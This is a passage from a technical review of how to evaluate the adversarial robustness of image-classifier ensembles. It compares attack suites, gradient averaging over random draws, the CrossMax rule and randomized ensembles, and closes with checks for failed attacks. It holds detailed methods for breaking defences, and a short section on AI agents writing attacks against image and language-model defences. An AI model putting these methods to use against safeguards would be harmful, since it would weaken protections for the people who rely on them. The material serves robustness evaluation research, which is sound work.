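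The exception on ImageNet was probably MixedNUTS, the only one of the five that combines two classifiers. PGD left it at 67.5% accuracy, more than 8 points above any of the others, and a weak attack can produce that kind of lead. If MixedNUTS was the exception, PGD failed only on the ensemble and was accurate on the four single classifiers.

This sample of models also favours PGD. A classifier that masks its gradients may score well under PGD but usually does badly under AutoAttack, so it is unlikely to rank high on the leaderboard. The agreement on ImageNet supports using PGD as a quick first test of an adversarially trained classifier, but it doesn't justify trusting PGD on a new ensemble trained to make its members' gradients differ.

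### How much the suite changes ensemble results

The combining rule can make a large difference even when the members have had adversarial training. Yu and colleagues tested adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles of three sizes on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03.

| Members | Combining rule | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Averaging probabilities | 83.8% | 44.9% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
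| 5 | Averaging probabilities | 86.1% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 40.8% |
| 8 | Averaging probabilities | 86.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| 3 | Voting | 83.7% | 55.4% | 40.0% | 38.2% |
| 5 | Voting | 86.1% | 44.3% | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| 8 | Voting | 86.5% | 37.2% | 35.5% | 34.0% |

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, AutoAttack improves on PGD by one or two points, and MORA hardly improves on AutoAttack. On the three-member ensemble, two other automated attacks, A3 and CAA, came within 0.05 points of both. When four attacks that work differently give such similar results, the robustness estimate is probably close to the truth, though all four could be missing the same adversarial examples.

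With three voting members, accuracy is 15 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is enough to reverse PGD's ranking of voting above averaging. With eight voters, the gap is less than two points. PGD therefore also exaggerates the effect of adding members, since going from three voters to eight lowers accuracy by 18 points under PGD but only 4 under AutoAttack.

Adding members made these ensembles less robust under every combining rule and attack. Yu and colleagues conclude that enlarging an ensemble can reduce its robustness. The drop could also reflect a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images, since the latter rose by about three points while robust accuracy fell by about the same amount. In DVERGE, each member trains on its own adversarial examples and on images made to fool the other members, and the share of the latter grows as members are added. The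 evidence is limited because the repeated tests all used the same trained weights.

AutoAttack adds more when the members have only diversity training. On an ensemble of three DVERGE members with averaged probabilities, accuracy at ε = 0.01 was 44.5% under PGD and 30.6% under AutoAttack. MORA lowered accuracy by another 5 points, so AutoAttack found only about three quarters of the adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

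### A fourth combining rule

Some ensembles score each class by the highest probability that any member gives it, so one badly fooled member can be enough to make the ensemble wrong. Suppose two members give the true class 0.95 and 0.90, while a third gives a wrong class 0.97. Taking the maximum gives the wrong label, although averaging the members' probabilities would give the right one.

In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), Deng and Mu tested this rule alongside averaging on CIFAR-10, using eight-member ensembles, an attack budget of 8/255 and 20-step PGD. CLDL is a newer form of diversity training that uses both the members' predictions and their gradients.

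| Training | Average: PGD | Average: AutoAttack | Maximum: PGD | Maximum: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 41.4% | 39.2% | 41.1% | 35.2% |
| ADP | 39.6% | 35.5% | 36.6% | 27.7% |
| GAL | 41.7% | 36.8% | 32.0% | 9.3% |
| CLDL | 45.3% | 37.0% | 39.3% | 15.3% |

The DVERGE result with averaging is close to the 39.4% that Yu and colleagues found for eight adversarially trained members at almost the same budget, which is reassuring because the two evaluations were separate.

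PGD again produces the wrong ranking: with averaging, CLDL leads DVERGE by about 4 points under PGD but trails it by 2 under AutoAttack. PGD's errors are much larger with the maximum rule, at 23 points for GAL and 24 for CLDL. This may be because the gradient of a maximum passes through only one member for each class, usually a confident one whose softmax is nearly flat. A longer PGD run would probably have narrowed some of these gaps, since 20 steps is few for an ensemble.

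Deng and Mu's training method, iGAT, generates adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and assigns each one mostly to the members that handle it best. It also penalises the most confident wrong prediction by any member. When the members' predictions were averaged, iGAT raised ADP's accuracy by 6.6 points under PGD and 4.8 under AutoAttack, so most of the gain remained. It raised DVERGE's by 1.1 points under PGD but only 0.3 under AutoAttack. For CLDL on CIFAR-100, a gain of 0.3 points under PGD became a loss of 1.2 under AutoAttack. A suite is especially useful for checking claims like the last two, where the reported improvement is smaller than the possible error in PGD's estimate.

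They also prove that, under certain assumptions, combining two members by averaging or by taking the maximum reduces the average error on pairs of very similar images from different classes. The theorem doesn't guarantee any level of robust accuracy, and GAL with the maximum rule has a robust accuracy of only 9.3%.

### What a certificate adds

An attack suite can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, however many attacks it contains. A proof that no change within the budget alters the label gives a lower bound. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST classifier that has both bounds. The original paper reported 96.38% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. No future attack at that budget can therefore lower the figure by more than 0.64 points.

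Few ensembles have both bounds. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, certify ensembles of five members with randomized smoothing. This method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the ensemble, and returns the most common label. Suppose that label has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$. Then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

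$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. They set $p_B=1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.25 and $p_A$ = 0.977, for instance, R is about 0.5.

The proof holds regardless of how the ensemble combines its members or whether its gradients are useful. But $p_A$ has to be estimated from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on $p_A$ is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Labeling that many copies with a five-member ensemble takes half a million forward passes per image.

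The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The ensemble's members are trained at different noise levels, and those that certify more images get more weight.

| Classifier | σ | R = 0 | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.25 | 76% | 59% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Ensemble | 0.25 | 76% | 63% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
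| Single | 1.00 | 42% | 31% | 23% | 11% | 3% |
| Ensemble | 1.00 | 47% | 37% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

At σ = 0.25, combining members raises certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 12 points. Certified accuracy is measured without an attack, so a weak attack can't explain the gain. But an earlier weighted ensemble had already reached 46% certified accuracy at that radius, so only 3 of the 12 points come from the new method, and the rest come from combining smoothed classifiers, which the earlier ensemble also did.

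These guarantees are modest by the standards of the usual ℓ∞ test. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 is just enough to cover every change an attacker could make within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ensemble certifies only 10% of images at this radius, with 47% accuracy on unaltered images. Smoothing against ℓ2 changes is an inefficient way to certify an ℓ∞ budget, so the true robust accuracy may be much higher than 10%.

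Sadig and colleagues also attacked their ensemble, but the results don't provide a good upper bound to compare with the certificates. They ran three of AutoAttack's four parts, leaving out Square, and attacked one member at a time instead of the combined prediction. The ensemble also adds noise when it makes predictions, to obscure its gradients. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the attacks succeeded on 46% of images for the ensemble and 97% for a single smoothed classifier. Much of that difference may come from the test, because only the single classifier was attacked as a whole.

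The attacked and certified ensembles may not be the same classifier. The attacked ensemble classified 81% of unaltered images correctly, while the certified version of the same method reached at most 76%. The two tests give a useful pair of bounds only if they use the same weights, noise, combining rule, norm and budget.

### Can a tool replace a hand-built attack?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool can replace an attack that a person designs for the particular defence. Their evidence was thirteen defences they had broken, many of which had passed tests their designers described as adaptive. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper mainly about language models, similarly reports that in research on images, the best approach against most defences was for a person to write and run an attack.

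Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. Even without adaptation, it would have corrected the robustness figures in almost every paper they examined. On ensembles, however, the hand-designed MORA attack beat it by up to 11 points, and a purpose-built attack broke Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which had scored well under AutoAttack.

Some tools are designed to adapt themselves. Adaptive Auto Attack (A3) uses observed gradient directions to choose better starting points. (Another tool called A3, which searches over attacks and losses, isn't the one in the table.) Composite Adversarial Attacks (CAA) uses a genetic algorithm to find a good sequence of attacks for the model under test from a large pool of existing ones. Yu and colleagues compared A3 and CAA with AutoAttack and MORA on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01.

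| Ensemble | Combining rule | AutoAttack | A3 | CAA | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE, 3 members | Averaging probabilities | 30.6% | 33.4% | 33.0% | 25.3% |
| ADP, 5 members | Voting | 10.1% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| GAL, 8 members | Averaging logits | 30.9% | 40.9% | 31.2% | 30.7% |
| GAL, 8 members | Voting | 31.4% | 30.4% | 30.9% | 20.2% |

CAA's search almost matched the hand-designed attack on the ADP ensemble, but on the other three ensembles it did no better than AutoAttack or only slightly better. A3 was sometimes stronger than AutoAttack and once 10 points weaker, even though it could use up to 12,000 steps per image. A search of this kind can only recombine the attacks in its pool, and presumably none of them reweighted the members of an ensemble. MORA's designers also ran these tests themselves, and they had more reason to tune their own attack than its rivals.

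AI agents don't have that limitation, because they can read the defence's paper and code and write a new attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* as a benchmark for this task. They started from 612,495 papers, found 211 varied image defences with public code, and managed to run the defences from 46 of those papers, in 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent gets the defence's code and a description of the defence, and must write a program that produces adversarial examples.

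The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), came out in July 2025 with these results.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. The course's exercises are real defences rewritten to be easy to analyse, so much of the difficulty probably lies in working with messy research code. People struggle with this code too, and most of the repositories wouldn't run after a few hours of manual work, often because of outdated libraries or missing instructions.

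The benchmark doesn't cleanly measure the skill that Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. Gradient-free search can break some of its defences without any insight into how they work. For others, a model may have seen a published attack in training, although giving the agents the attack paper hardly improved their success rate. The researchers also warn that a successful attack on one of their implementations doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, since their version may use worse settings or be simplified.

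All these figures come from models available by mid-2025. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so 37% is probably well below what they can do now. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It proposes making such automated research the minimum standard for testing defences. The result may not carry over fully to images, because earlier automated attacks on language models were weak, while PGD was already a strong starting point for images.

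AI agents can now write an attack for a particular defence, which used to take a person. Tramèr and colleagues are still right that passing an automated test doesn't make a defence robust, and this applies to agents as much as to AutoAttack. In the 2025 results, agents failed on most of the real defences, so an agent's failure was little evidence that a defence was robust. Anyone can verify a success without trusting the agent, by checking the altered images. For an ensemble, that check should be separate code that the agent can't edit, and it should apply the real combining rule and measure each change against the budget.

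## Ensembles with random inputs or unusual combining rules

Some ensembles can give the same image a different label on each query, because they add random noise to it or pick a member at random. Others combine their members with a rule that blocks most of the gradient. Ensemble Everything Everywhere adds noise and uses such a rule. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack but 11.3% under an attack designed for it, at the same budget.

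### Averaging gradients over random draws

Let θ be everything the classifier draws at random on one query, such as the noise it adds. A white-box attacker knows how the classifier draws θ but not which value it will draw next. Plain PGD computes each gradient from a single draw. Part of that gradient is specific to that draw, so the resulting step may not help the attack on the next draw.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over m draws at every step:

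$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(f(x,\theta),y)\big]\ \approx\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(x,\theta_j),y\big).$$

Suppose the average gradient at one pixel value is μ, and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4μ. A single draw gives the right sign 60% of the time. Averaging 16 draws raises this to 84%, and averaging 64 raises it to 98%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used expectation over transformation (EOT) to break several published defences. One of them resized each ImageNet photograph at random and padded it with a border of random width. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of sizes and positions, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called a broader attack "computationally impossible". An EOT attack that drew new sizes and positions at every step reduced accuracy to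 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defence switched off random parts of the network, and its designers had tested it with only a single gradient step. Averaging gradients over ten random draws per step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at the same ε.

*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out that EOT improves the gradient at the current image but gives no information about the gradient nearby, so the attack can still get stuck. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) adds that the averaged gradient can remain very noisy, and that averaging the loss doesn't match the decision rule of a classifier that averages its outputs. For example, if two draws assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 to the true class, the average cross-entropy is 2.36, but the cross-entropy of the average probability is 0.79.

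### More draws, more steps or more restarts

Averaging the gradient over m random draws makes each step of an attack more accurate but multiplies the computation by m. Taking more steps also reduces the effect of noise, because errors in different steps partly cancel, and it lets the image move further. Restarts help when the attack gets stuck, but they don't make the gradients more accurate.

Taking small steps can give much of the benefit of averaging. Suppose the best position for the pixel value above, whose gradient sign is right 60% of the time, is at the edge of the budget. After the value reaches the edge, wrong steps keep moving it back, so it is about two steps away on average. That distance is half the budget with steps of ε/4, but only a twentieth with steps of ε/40. Averaging 16 draws would cut it to about a quarter of a step.

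Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested the trade-off between the number of steps and the number of draws per step on a classifier that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees. At a budget of 8/255, an attack with ten steps of five draws each and one with 50 single-draw steps both succeeded on every image. When they removed EOT from published attacks on five random defences and adjusted the steps, the attacks still succeeded on 96 to 100% of images. Against the resizing defence, 200 single-draw steps did as well as the published attack did with 1,000 steps of 30 draws each. Against another defence, an attack with 40,000 tiny single-draw steps succeeded on 98.4% of images, compared with 100% for one with 100 steps of 1,000 draws each.

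Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random draws, reportedly helps only when a defence is random enough, and some newer defences are. In *DRIFT* (2025), increasing the draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered a defence's accuracy by about 19 points at 8/255. More than 6 of those points came between 10 and 20 draws, so 20 may still be too few. The number of steps stayed fixed, so a longer run with smaller steps might have found some of the same adversarial examples. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) used EOT in a transfer attack, where five draws worked much better than one but ten worked little better than five. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* used 40 draws against a defence that hides random pixels. No single number of draws suits every defence, so an evaluator should double the steps and the draws separately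 and see whether either lowers accuracy.

### Scoring a classifier that changes its answer

Robust accuracy needs a more careful definition when the predicted label is random. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier on 30% of queries, so that accuracy on that image is 70% per query. The image almost certainly counts as robust if an attack must succeed ten times out of ten, but has only a 3% chance of counting as robust if one success in ten is enough.

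Athalye and colleagues used the ten-out-of-ten rule as an extra check on their attacks, so their results don't depend on a few lucky draws. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success. This attacker becomes more likely to succeed with every query to a random classifier, but gains nothing from resubmitting an image to one that always uses the same draw.

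Lucas and colleagues also fixed the random draws in three defences to test whether the randomness made them robust. Accuracy under attack hardly changed for two of them, though for randomized smoothing this held only with at least about five noisy copies of each image. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Its accuracy was 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two fixed patterns. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise.

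The remaining 21-point gap may exist because random noise weakened the attack, or because the attack on the fixed version found changes that work only against that one noise pattern. Testing those altered images on fresh draws of the noise would help separate the two explanations.

If an attacker makes many restarts and keeps whichever image fools the randomized classifier once, some of the successes will be luck. To measure accuracy per query, the evaluator should classify the final images again with new random draws.

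### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble from a single network in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their method makes four versions of a CIFAR image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. It adds noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels in each direction, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then enlarges them all to the same size and stacks them into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three. The human eye inspired this design, as it constantly makes small movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution.

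The ensemble's members are simple linear classifiers, each trained to predict the label from one layer of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack on the network's final prediction hardly affected the predictions from most earlier layers. Attacks on early, middle and late layers each mainly fooled layers in the same part of the network. The researchers therefore hoped that a combination of these predictions would be hard to fool.

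They combined the members with a new rule called CrossMax. Averaging logits lets one badly fooled member decide the label, and CrossMax is meant to prevent that. It has three steps:

1. Subtract each member's highest logit from all its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest of the resulting scores across all members.
3. Take the median of the members' scores for each class. For members taken from layers of one network, take the third-highest score instead, because some layers are much less accurate than others.

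Suppose the image shows a dog and an attack has made one of three members very confident that it is a cat. Each cell gives the scores for dog, cat and car.

| | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
| Member 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Member 3 | 1, 12, 0 | −11, 0, −12 | −11, 0, −9 |

Averaging the logits gives 3.3, 6.0 and 0.3, so the ensemble would predict "cat". The medians after step 2 are 0, −1 and −2, so CrossMax predicts "dog". Making member 3 even more confident wouldn't change that, so the attacker has to fool a second member, as with voting.

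The same example shows why CrossMax is hard to attack with gradients. The dog score is exactly 0 as long as two members rank "dog" first, so its gradient is zero. The cat score is the difference between member 2's cat and dog logits, so its gradient gives the attack no information about how to raise the score through member 1. After a small change to the image, a different member may supply the median, which changes the gradient abruptly. Even with dozens of layers as members, each class score depends on at most two of them at a time.

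### The evidence for the defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their models at 8/255 with a version of AutoAttack for randomized classifiers. None of the models in the first three rows had adversarial training.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Network with multi-resolution input | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With layer predictions combined by CrossMax | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such ensembles combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
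| Best model on the RobustBench leaderboard | 73.7% | 42.7% |

A few epochs of adversarial training raised the results for the three combined ensembles to 78.1% and 51.3%, well above the leaderboard.

Those tests used few images, only 128 for all the CIFAR-10 figures here, so the 71.9% has a sampling error of about 8 points either way. For the multi-resolution network on CIFAR-10, the paper also reports accuracies of 32.8% and 21.9% under the two attacks in the suite. The suite's headline figure of 41.4% shouldn't be higher than either. It probably comes from classifying the final images again with new random draws.

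The evidence for CrossMax itself came from ten ordinary networks attacked with perturbations of up to 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 4% with the median alone, 22% with the full rule, and 0% with the rule's first two steps reversed. Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought it very unlikely that CrossMax was masking gradients. But they measured this gain with two gradient attacks, and accuracy under those attacks would also be higher if the rule only made the gradient less useful to the attacker.

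Their most striking evidence was the images their attacks produced. They started from a plain grey image, took 400 gradient steps towards a chosen class, and got a recognisable apple or girl. The same procedure on an ordinary network produces something that looks like noise. When they allowed large changes to a photograph of a pear, the attack added an edge down the middle and turned the pear into two apples. They proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it usually make sense to people.

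Other experiments in the same paper weaken that argument. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognisable pictures by attacking ordinary ImageNet classifiers without the defence, using added noise, random shifts of the image and changes built from several resolutions. The defence does much the same to its input. Its image-like gradients could therefore come from this processing rather than from an absence of small adversarial changes.

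### From 61.8% to 11.3%

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attacked a version of the defence on 100 images with a budget of 8/255. The table gives their corrected results from 2025, because an error in the paper's first version let some changes exceed the budget. Each attack on CIFAR-10 builds on the one above it.

| Attack | Accuracy | What the change repaired |
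|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | Too short a search |
| PGD on a version that averages its members, then tested on the real ensemble | 32.6% | The poor gradient of CrossMax |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | Noise in the gradient |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | Adversarial examples that the search still missed |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% under AutoAttack to 14% under the final attack.

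Replacing CrossMax with an average made the largest difference, at 21 points. With an average, every member contributes to the gradient, including the ones that CrossMax ignores at that moment. As with a softened vote, the attack is judged only by the real ensemble's output on the resulting images.

EOT lowered accuracy by only 5 points, but this doesn't rule out that the randomness hindered the attack, because 500 steps had probably averaged out much of the noise already, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Each figure also depends on the order in which the changes were made. EOT might have lowered accuracy more with fewer steps, or less while CrossMax was still blocking most of the gradient.

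The tuned attack took up to 400 steps, fewer than the plain PGD run, so its gain didn't come from a longer search. It used a variant of Auto-PGD that starts with a budget of 3ε, shrinks it to 2ε and finishes at ε. When ε is 8/255, these budgets are 24, 16 and 8 grey levels. The larger region contains more misclassified images, so the attack is more likely to find a direction that leads to one. Each time the budget shrinks, the attack clips the current change to the new limit and continues.

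For example, the second limit, 16 grey levels, would reduce changes of +24, −10 and +3 to three pixel values to +16, −10 and +3. If the attack made no further changes, the last limit would leave +8, −8 and +3. Clipping may make the ensemble classify the image correctly again, but the later steps start from a promising direction instead of a random one. The attack is judged only on the final image, which has to stay within 8 grey levels of the original. The Brendel–Bethge attack on the ADP ensemble also started from misclassified images outside the budget.

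The 11.3% accuracy was measured on 100 images, so its sampling error is about 6 percentage points either way. That is far too small to explain the gap between this result and the original claim, and a stronger attack might lower accuracy further.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) is a reply to the first version of the attack. The attackers had used a small demonstration model, so Fort attacked a larger one that combines predictions from all 54 layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed above 20%. The larger model therefore appears somewhat more robust, but this preliminary figure is less than half of the 46.3% in the original paper.

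Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count as failures. At a lecture, the audience saw two altered images and a short list of classes. Most people labeled the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the model had. If a change within the budget alters what people see, the original label is no longer a fair standard. But we can't tell how often this happens from two images and a short list of answers, and CIFAR images are so small and blurry that people misread some of them even when they are unaltered. To adjust the 14% or 20% for this effect, someone would have to show people a random sample of the successful attacks alongside the original images.

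### Drawing one member at random

Another kind of random ensemble picks a single member for each query and returns that member's label. This costs no more to run than one classifier. If it picks member i with probability $\alpha_i$, its accuracy on an image is the total probability of the members that are right:

$$A(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[F_i(x)=y\big].$$

Robust accuracy is the average, over the test images, of the lowest value of A that any change within the budget can produce for each image. An image's score can be anything from 0 to 1, so an attack that fools one of two equally likely members lowers the score by half.

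In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed building such ensembles from two members with a method called boosted adversarial training. The first member gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains on adversarial examples made for the first. They tested the pair with PGD on the expected loss, which is the average of the members' losses weighted by $\alpha_i$. With only two members, the attacker can compute this average exactly instead of sampling.

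Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this attack can fail even when all the members are linear. (They abbreviate it APGD, which usually means Auto-PGD.) The earlier example with two pixel values shows the problem. Its members had the margins 3a − b − 0.8 and −a + 3b − 0.8, and the image was at (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the ensemble picks each member half the time and the budget is 0.07.

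| Attack | (a, b) | Member 1 | Member 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100% |
| PGD on the expected loss | (0.43, 0.43) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Attack on member 1 | (0.43, 0.57) | −0.08 | 0.48 | 50% |

PGD on the expected loss lowers both margins but fools neither member. It ends at the same point from every random start, so restarts don't help. The attack fails even though the gradient is exact, because a higher average loss doesn't always mean more members are wrong. Here, drawing a member at random is less robust than averaging the two margins, since no change within 0.07 would fool the average.

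Dbouk and Shanbhag designed ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers). The attack goes through the members in order, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each member, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and changes the image further in that direction. This push is large enough to fool a linear member whenever the budget allows. The attack then computes the ensemble's exact accuracy and keeps the new change only if it doesn't raise accuracy. On neural networks, it repeats this in small steps, because each boundary estimate is reliable only near the current image.

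The table compares adversarially trained single classifiers with random pairs built with Pinot and colleagues' method. The budget is 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Single, PGD | Pair, PGD on the expected loss | Pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
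| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under PGD, the second member seems to add 11 to 15 points of accuracy. Under ARC, it lowers accuracy on every dataset, although the gap on SVHN is too small to mean much. On CIFAR-10, the best policy under ARC was always to use the first member. Running PGD with ten random restarts on CIFAR-10 left accuracy slightly higher, at 63.0%. The restarts maximized expected loss, which is not the same as minimizing accuracy.

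Simple arithmetic could have shown that the 61.1% was too high. The ensemble picked its first member, the single classifier with 45.7% robust accuracy, about 90% of the time. Attacking that member alone leaves the ensemble with a robust accuracy of at most 0.9 × 45.7% + 10%, or about 51%, even if the second member is always right. The same bound applies to any ensemble that draws its members at random. If it picks member $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, and that member has robust accuracy $\mathrm{RA}_i$, the ensemble's robust accuracy is at most $\alpha_i\mathrm{RA}_i+1-\alpha_i$.

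Diversity training can widen the gap between an ensemble's accuracy under PGD on the expected loss and its accuracy under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested an ensemble that picks one of three DVERGE members at random with equal probability. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its accuracy was 43.4% under PGD and 14.9% under ARC. Few of the images made to fool one member fooled another, but ARC could still find changes that fooled several at once.

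But ARC isn't always the stronger attack. In the example with two pixel values, raising the budget to 0.12 lets the attacker fool both members by lowering a and b together. PGD on the expected loss finds this change and reduces accuracy to 0%. The linear version of ARC fools member 1, then tries a change that fools member 2 but makes member 1 correct again, so it leaves accuracy at 50%. It is guaranteed to fool at least one member if that is possible, but not to fool as many as possible. An evaluator should run both attacks, along with PGD on each member, and keep the change that gives the lowest exact accuracy on each image.

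## Checking a failed attack and reporting the result

When an ensemble keeps high accuracy under attack, several checks can show that the attack was weak, but passing them all doesn't prove it was strong. It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, because a bug in the code would make the later ones meaningless.

### Start with the code

Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a similar model that has no defence. For an ensemble, the natural control has the same number of members, the same architecture and the same combining rule, but ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack should reduce its accuracy almost to zero. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, got 0% on an undefended network with 100 steps of PGD. The attack on the control also needs enough steps, since Grefenstette and colleagues' ordinary two-member ensemble still had 38%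 accuracy after 20. If the control's accuracy stays well above zero after a long attack, the evaluator should stop and find the bug.

PGD should also beat FGSM at the same budget on nearly every image. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) includes a reply to the complaint that the evaluation of a defence called Sabre failed this check. According to the reply, iterative attacks do better only if they stop changing an image once the model misclassifies it, and the usual implementations don't stop. This may well explain the result, but it means the attack found adversarial examples and then lost them. Saving the first adversarial example found for each image fixes this.

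*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes an evaluation in which the batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, kept updating their statistics during the attack, so the model kept changing. Freezing these layers and raising the step count from 20 to 75 lowered robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. With an ensemble, the code has to freeze these layers in every member.

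The other bug was in the original evaluation of EMPIR, the mixed-precision ensemble. The attack pushed each image away from the label the ensemble predicted, not from the true label. If the ensemble had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. Counting all images misclassified before the attack as errors, without attacking them, avoids the problem.

### Six warning signs

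Pintor and colleagues define six indicators of a failed attack, which code can compute automatically.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a differentiable approximation of the faulty part |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient over random draws or nearby points |
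| Silent success | The model got an earlier image wrong but the final one right | Keep the best image from the run |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model but not the real one | Use a closer substitute or another loss |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

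They check for the first two faults on ten images before the main attack, because either one would waste the full run's computation. After the run they check for the next three, and try an unlimited budget only if the attack is still failing.

On the ADP ensemble, the original ten-step attack triggered the incomplete-optimisation warning on every image. Raising the step count to 100 lowered accuracy from 48% to 0%. But these two figures may be for different budgets, since the 48% matches the published result at ε = 0.01, while Pintor and colleagues give 8/255 as their budget for CIFAR models. At 0.01, Tramèr and colleagues still measured 10% accuracy after 250 steps.

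Silent success, in which an attack finds an image that fools the model but doesn't return it, is easy to overlook because standard software can cause it. The PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last image even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which can hide a success if the evaluator attacks a substitute for the real model. For example, if the ensemble votes and the evaluator runs AutoAttack on a softened version of the vote, a failed run won't return any of the images it tried, even if the real vote was wrong on one of them.

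A warning doesn't show how far off the accuracy is. On five adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, attacks with no limit on perturbation size failed on two to five of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong, because an attack can get stuck far outside the 8/255 budget without having missed an adversarial example inside it. Pintor and colleagues also caution that a run with no warnings doesn't show that the model is robust.

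### A test with a known answer

Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack on a modified model that is certain to have an adversarial example for every image. They keep the whole network except its last layer. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Make 999 randomly altered copies that stay slightly inside the budget, and one copy at a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel value has changed by ε.
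2. Pass the original and all the copies through the network, stopping before the last layer.
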